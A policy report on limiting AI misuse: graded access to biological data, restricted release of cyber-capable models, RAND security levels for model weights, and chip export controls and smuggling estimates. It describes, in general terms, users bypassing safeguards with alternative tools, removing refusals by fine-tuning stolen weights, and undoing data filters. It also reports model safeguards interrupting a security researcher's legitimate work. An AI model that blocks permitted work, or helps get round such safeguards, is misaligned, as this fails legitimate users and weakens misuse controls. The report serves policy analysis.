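AI agents could weaken restricted release in other ways. RAND warns that they may enable people with limited knowledge of biology to use existing tools. The Frontier Model Forum says they may also help users bypass a safeguard by finding alternative tools, which would weaken any system that depends on restricting individual tools or datasets. GovAI still recommends access programmes that verify customers for powerful biological models, in addition to data filtering. Verification seems most worthwhile for models that are expensive to train or depend on unpublished data.

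### Grading access to biological data

All 72 attempts began with suitable training data, so the AISI test didn't measure how much harder the task would be without it. It would probably be much harder, because an agent can write a program it has never seen but can't deduce what a new mutation does to a virus. Somebody has to measure that, which takes samples, equipment and months of work. Other data can partly make up for what is missing, since the filtered protein models in the study by Maiwald and colleagues regained some of their ability from data that the filter had allowed.

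*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* argues that data controls may be among the most effective measures when computing power and programming help are widely available. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, each with its own technical restrictions. A dataset's level depends on how much training a model on it could contribute to dangerous abilities.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) put the case to a wider audience in *Science*. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the proposal would keep most biological data open and protect only a narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse. Axios also says that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. That may overstate their support, because Yassif, a signatory who wrote about the proposals for NTI, describes a statement, made after a 2025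 conference, that called for a wider range of measures.

Yassif thinks removing data that is already public would be futile and might harm public health. But most of the data that future biological models will need doesn't exist yet, so laboratories could control it from the start. She leaves open whether the rules could cover only human pathogens or would have to cover much more.

Graded access could also make some data easier to get. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) complains that American biological data sits in separate, incompatible collections, and proposes a managed system partly to help researchers use it. But during an outbreak, scientists need data on a dangerous virus within days, so any such system would need a way to grant exceptions quickly. As with filtering, the system would hardly affect a state that generates its own data.

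### Who is shut out, and who decides

Restrictions affect honest users immediately. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Graham Helton (2026) describes how Anthropic's new safeguards interrupted his work in April. OpenAI concedes that its standard biological safeguards can create "high friction" for legitimate scientists. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers say that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

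The 2 percent completion rate supports that complaint for advanced offensive work. OpenAI could reply that most defenders need help with code review and repairs, which the test didn't cover, and that people who need more can apply for Daybreak Red. Anthropic similarly lets individuals apply for its lowest tier. These replies are reasonable, but applying takes time, and an attacker can use an open-weight model without applying.

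The companies also gain power over others. Anthropic declined to name the new participants when it expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in June, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026). It can also choose who examines its models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model AISI had been left out of testing before release.

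Government control of access also has problems. After the June order, US officials cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American organisations. John Coleman, a lawyer at a free-speech organisation, objected that nobody knew how the government had chosen them. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he supported extensive safety testing but disliked the idea of "the government picking the customers."

Foreign defenders have the least certain access. Bug.hr's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu* reports that AISI was at first the only known group outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview, and that foreign banks, regulators and governments pressed for access. The June expansion covered more than 15 countries, nearly all American allies or partners. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that Anthropic had invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Constantin (2026),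 in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the US order came 11 days later and cut ENISA off, while some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version.

In early June, Anthropic defended its restrictions on Mythos by saying that a public release needed safeguards no company had yet developed. Excluded countries also benefit from some of the work done with restricted models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and the repairs protect Firefox users everywhere. But a bank in an excluded country can't use the model to check software it wrote itself.

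## Stolen model weights and smuggled chips

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the provider's monitoring and can fine-tune away the model's refusals. Someone with enough advanced chips can train a new model and decide what safeguards, if any, it has. Both routes suit states better than other actors, because stealing weights takes rare intrusion skills, and training a model takes thousands of expensive chips and a team that knows how to use them.

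A state may need both stolen weights and smuggled chips, because a thief with few chips can ask a stolen model questions but can't run thousands of copies of it. A stolen model also goes out of date. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in hacking, so a state that steals a new model for its hacking skills may gain about half a year over people who wait for a free one. To stay ahead, it would have to steal again or train its own model.

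### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five levels of security for model weights, SL1 to SL5, one for each of its categories of operational capacity.

| Security level | Attackers it is meant to withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers (OC2) |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups (OC4) |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations (OC5) |

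The attacker's budget rises a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5, from $10 million to $1 billion, and the definitions become more cautious. An SL2 system "can likely thwart" most attacks in its category, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly" thwart the operations it is meant for.

Part of the difficulty is the number of ways in. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack. Suppose a developer has a 99 percent chance of having closed off each one properly. The chance that it has closed off all 38 is then:

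0.99^38 ≈ 68 percent

A state with enough staff to try every attack would have about a one-in-three chance of finding a way in. This figure is only an illustration, because some attacks are much harder than others and a weakness in one defence often goes with a weakness in another. But it shows why security that would satisfy most companies may not be enough against a state.

Stopping the most capable states will probably take new hardware and government help as well as money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with over 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip suppliers. The project's main product so far is a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). In June 2026 its online edition listed 43 controls, built on a catalogue from NIST, the US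 standards agency, and was meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft starts with buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan these years ahead.

*Open Questions*, by the standard's writers, asks whether AI chips that meet the standard's hardware requirements will be available in time. The standard may also require data to move on physical media instead of over a network, and its writers are looking for ways to spread a training run across several sites under that rule. A developer that adopted such a rule today might be safer but slower than its competitors, so few companies are likely to go first. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

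### What outsiders know about weight security

The standard's target date implies that its writers don't think any developer has reached SL5 yet. Outsiders know much less about which developers have reached the lower levels. A developer that names one of RAND's levels as a target in its safety policy hasn't necessarily met it, and publishing details of its defences would help attackers.

The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk published by FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers would probably confine them to data centres in future. Weights stored on a laptop would be far easier for an insider or a thief to steal than weights protected at SL5.

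No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole a leading model's weights. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview in April 2026 reportedly used the model through a contractor's environment, which is different from having a copy. But a theft could easily stay secret, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the victim may not notice. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that weights are safe.

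A state may also prefer to steal the knowledge of how to build a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 kinds of attack on this research know-how. They point out that it can't be locked away like a set of weights, because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. They add that a short conversation may reveal some of it. A state that steals a better training method still needs chips to use it.

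### What chip controls are for

BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, said its 2023 chip rules restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The controls are mainly a national security measure against China, but they also limit what an actor can do after other safety measures have failed.

How much chip export controls limit an actor depends on the task. Undoing the data filter in the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues tested took at most about 20 chip-hours, or less than a day on one chip, and no export control can prevent that. But training a leading model, or running thousands of copies of one, takes so many chips that a shortage can matter even to a large country.

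The rules have changed direction several times. The US restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to export the H20 there, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it lifted that restriction in July. China then restricted H20 imports.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25 percent fee. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips up to about the H200's performance and began reviewing applications case by case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Six senators had already introduced a bill that would block licences for chips more powerful than those then permitted, for at least 30 months, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to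 China* (2025).

### Estimates of smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected that actors linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year (CNAS, 2023). It later estimated that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year, but the share could have been anywhere from 1 to 40 percent.

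Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed later estimate. It converts all chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power, and compares its results with those from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table gives medians, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | Not covered | Not covered |
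| ChinaTalk | Starts from the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and about 3 percent of the world's. The company xAI had a similar amount at the time.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing outside China. In simplified form:

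smuggled chips ≈ chips in known cases × share that reached China / share of smuggling that comes to light

The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If half of these reached China and a quarter of all smuggling is discovered, the total reaching China is 564,000. The total is 1.4 million if only 10 percent is discovered, and 176,000 if 80 percent is. Epoch AI's full simulation gives similar figures, with a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

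The result therefore depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its central guess of about 25 percent on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. These comparisons are reasonable, but chip smugglers may be better or worse at hiding than tax evaders.

Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the known total. One is a prosecution of people affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia's inspections found about 86,000. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that US officials are investigating the company for smuggling. Huang told senators that Megaspeed had not diverted any hardware, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate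 fury over chip smuggling*. If he is right, the known total falls by about 40 percent. Epoch AI allows for this by using a range that starts at zero for the number of missing chips it counts.

The second estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles, then added an allowance for chips that buyers import themselves. This gave a median of 700,000 and an even wider range, because a seller may handle anywhere from a couple of hundred to 12,000 chips a year.

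Two methods gave similar answers, which makes the estimates more credible. But the three organisations' estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. The estimates are much stronger evidence that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips than they are for any particular number.

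### What the court cases establish

Court records have the opposite strengths. They describe particular shipments in detail, sometimes with admissions under oath, but only the ones that investigators found.

| Case | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three people affiliated with Super Micro, charged in March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers ordered, at least $510 million allegedly diverted to China | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
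| Four people accused of using the front company Janford Realtor, charged in November 2025 | Hundreds of chips | Charges include smuggling and money laundering |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | A plea agreement indicates that the chips reached China |
| Nine people in Taiwan, indicted in August 2026 | 74 of 130 servers allegedly entered China | Indictment |

The Super Micro figures come from AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence to China* (2026). A company in Southeast Asia ordered the $2.5 billion worth of servers. The only specific amount that prosecutors say went to China is a fifth of that, but Epoch AI notes that they also say "most" of the servers went there, so it assumes that between half and all of them did. Wally Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder, denies the charges and is due in court in May 2027. The broker Willy Sun pleaded guilty to four counts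 in November 2026 and has agreed to testify if asked, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

*Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reports that prosecutors in the Janford Realtor case allege that at least 50 H200s reached China, along with batches of H100s. The Super Micro case is far larger. If it had stayed hidden, anyone judging by prosecutions alone would have concluded that smuggling was a minor problem.

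Prosecutions also come late. The alleged Super Micro shipments took place in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026. By then, someone in China could have used the servers for months. Arrests don't recover the chips, though they may break up a network and deter other smugglers.

Nvidia says it provides no service or support for smuggled systems, which makes them a worse purchase, but this evidently hasn't stopped the trade. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress describes journalists' 2024 interviews with members of eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate in December 2026 that smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips. He has promised tracking software and a new chief compliance officer.

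### Renting chips abroad

Instead of smuggling restricted chips, a Chinese company could rent time on them in another country. Epoch AI left such rentals out of its estimates because US rules generally allowed them when the study appeared, with some limits on customers and uses.

The US did restrict Chinese companies' ownership of advanced chips abroad. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to receive these chips, wherever it was located. A subsidiary in Malaysia therefore couldn't import the chips without a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre.

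A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

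According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed in a data centre if the data centre starts using them for a restricted customer. Exporters must obtain records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. Like the identity checks in restricted release, the rule depends on the seller being able to find out who is really behind an account.

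Within the limit, a team with 750 H100s could train a model like those in *Deep Ignorance*, which took about 15,600 chip-hours, in less than a day. The team could also fine-tune or run much larger models. The rule will therefore probably hinder a company that trains flagship models far more than a group that wants to adapt one for a single purpose.

It is too early to measure the effect of the new American limits. Reuters reports that they could delay Z.ai's next flagship model into 2027, which suggests that Chinese developers take them seriously. The limits also burden companies in other countries. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips, unless they are headquartered in the US. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for some chip designers elsewhere, including in Israel.

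The same rule formally abolished an earlier, never-enforced rule that would have restricted exports of model weights as well as chips. American export law now puts more emphasis on hardware.

### Whether the controls work

Huang argued in December 2025 that the restrictions hadn't slowed China's progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Nvidia and its competitor AMD also say that tighter controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. Both companies would profit from more sales to China, but the argument has some support. Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer, raised over $1 billion when it went public that month, and its shares rose 500 percent. Investors evidently expected Chinese chipmakers to do well, but that doesn't show that these companies can make enough good chips.

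The best evidence that they don't yet make enough comes from DeepSeek, a Huawei customer. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked comments to investors by Liang Wenfeng, who runs the company. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000, or 8 percent. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Liang could have been using the shortage to excuse falling behind, but he had no obvious reason to make American policy look good.

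Grey-market prices also suggest that export controls make chips more expensive without keeping everyone from getting them. Epoch AI puts the resale price of smuggled chips at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In the two largest cases, the manufacturer's price works out at about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, so 660,000 of them would have cost about $11 billion without the markup and perhaps $17 billion to $22 billion with it. The controls have apparently added billions of dollars to Chinese companies' costs, but buyers who pay double still get the chips.

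Supporters and critics of the controls both cite strong Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Critics say the controls have failed because China could build K3 despite them. But Michael Kratsios of the White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it either smuggled or used remotely in Thailand. If that is true, K3 is evidence of poor enforcement and suggests that Chinese developers still need American chips. K3 would support the critics' argument much better if Moonshot had trained it entirely on Chinese chips.

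Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if the US had never restricted chips, so neither side can prove its case with existing models. The two sides disagree partly about timing. Transformer accepts that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking but argues that a lead of a few years could be decisive if AI soon starts to accelerate its own development. Someone who expects slower progress has more reason to worry about a strong Chinese chip industry in ten years.

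Preventing misuse may depend less on the total number of chips in China than on who can get a small share of them. One percent of Epoch AI's median estimate is 6,600 chips. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 starts at 64 chips, so if H100s are good enough, 6,600 would run about 100 copies of the model. A state that gave its hackers or weapons scientists priority over commercial developers could find that many even during a severe shortage.
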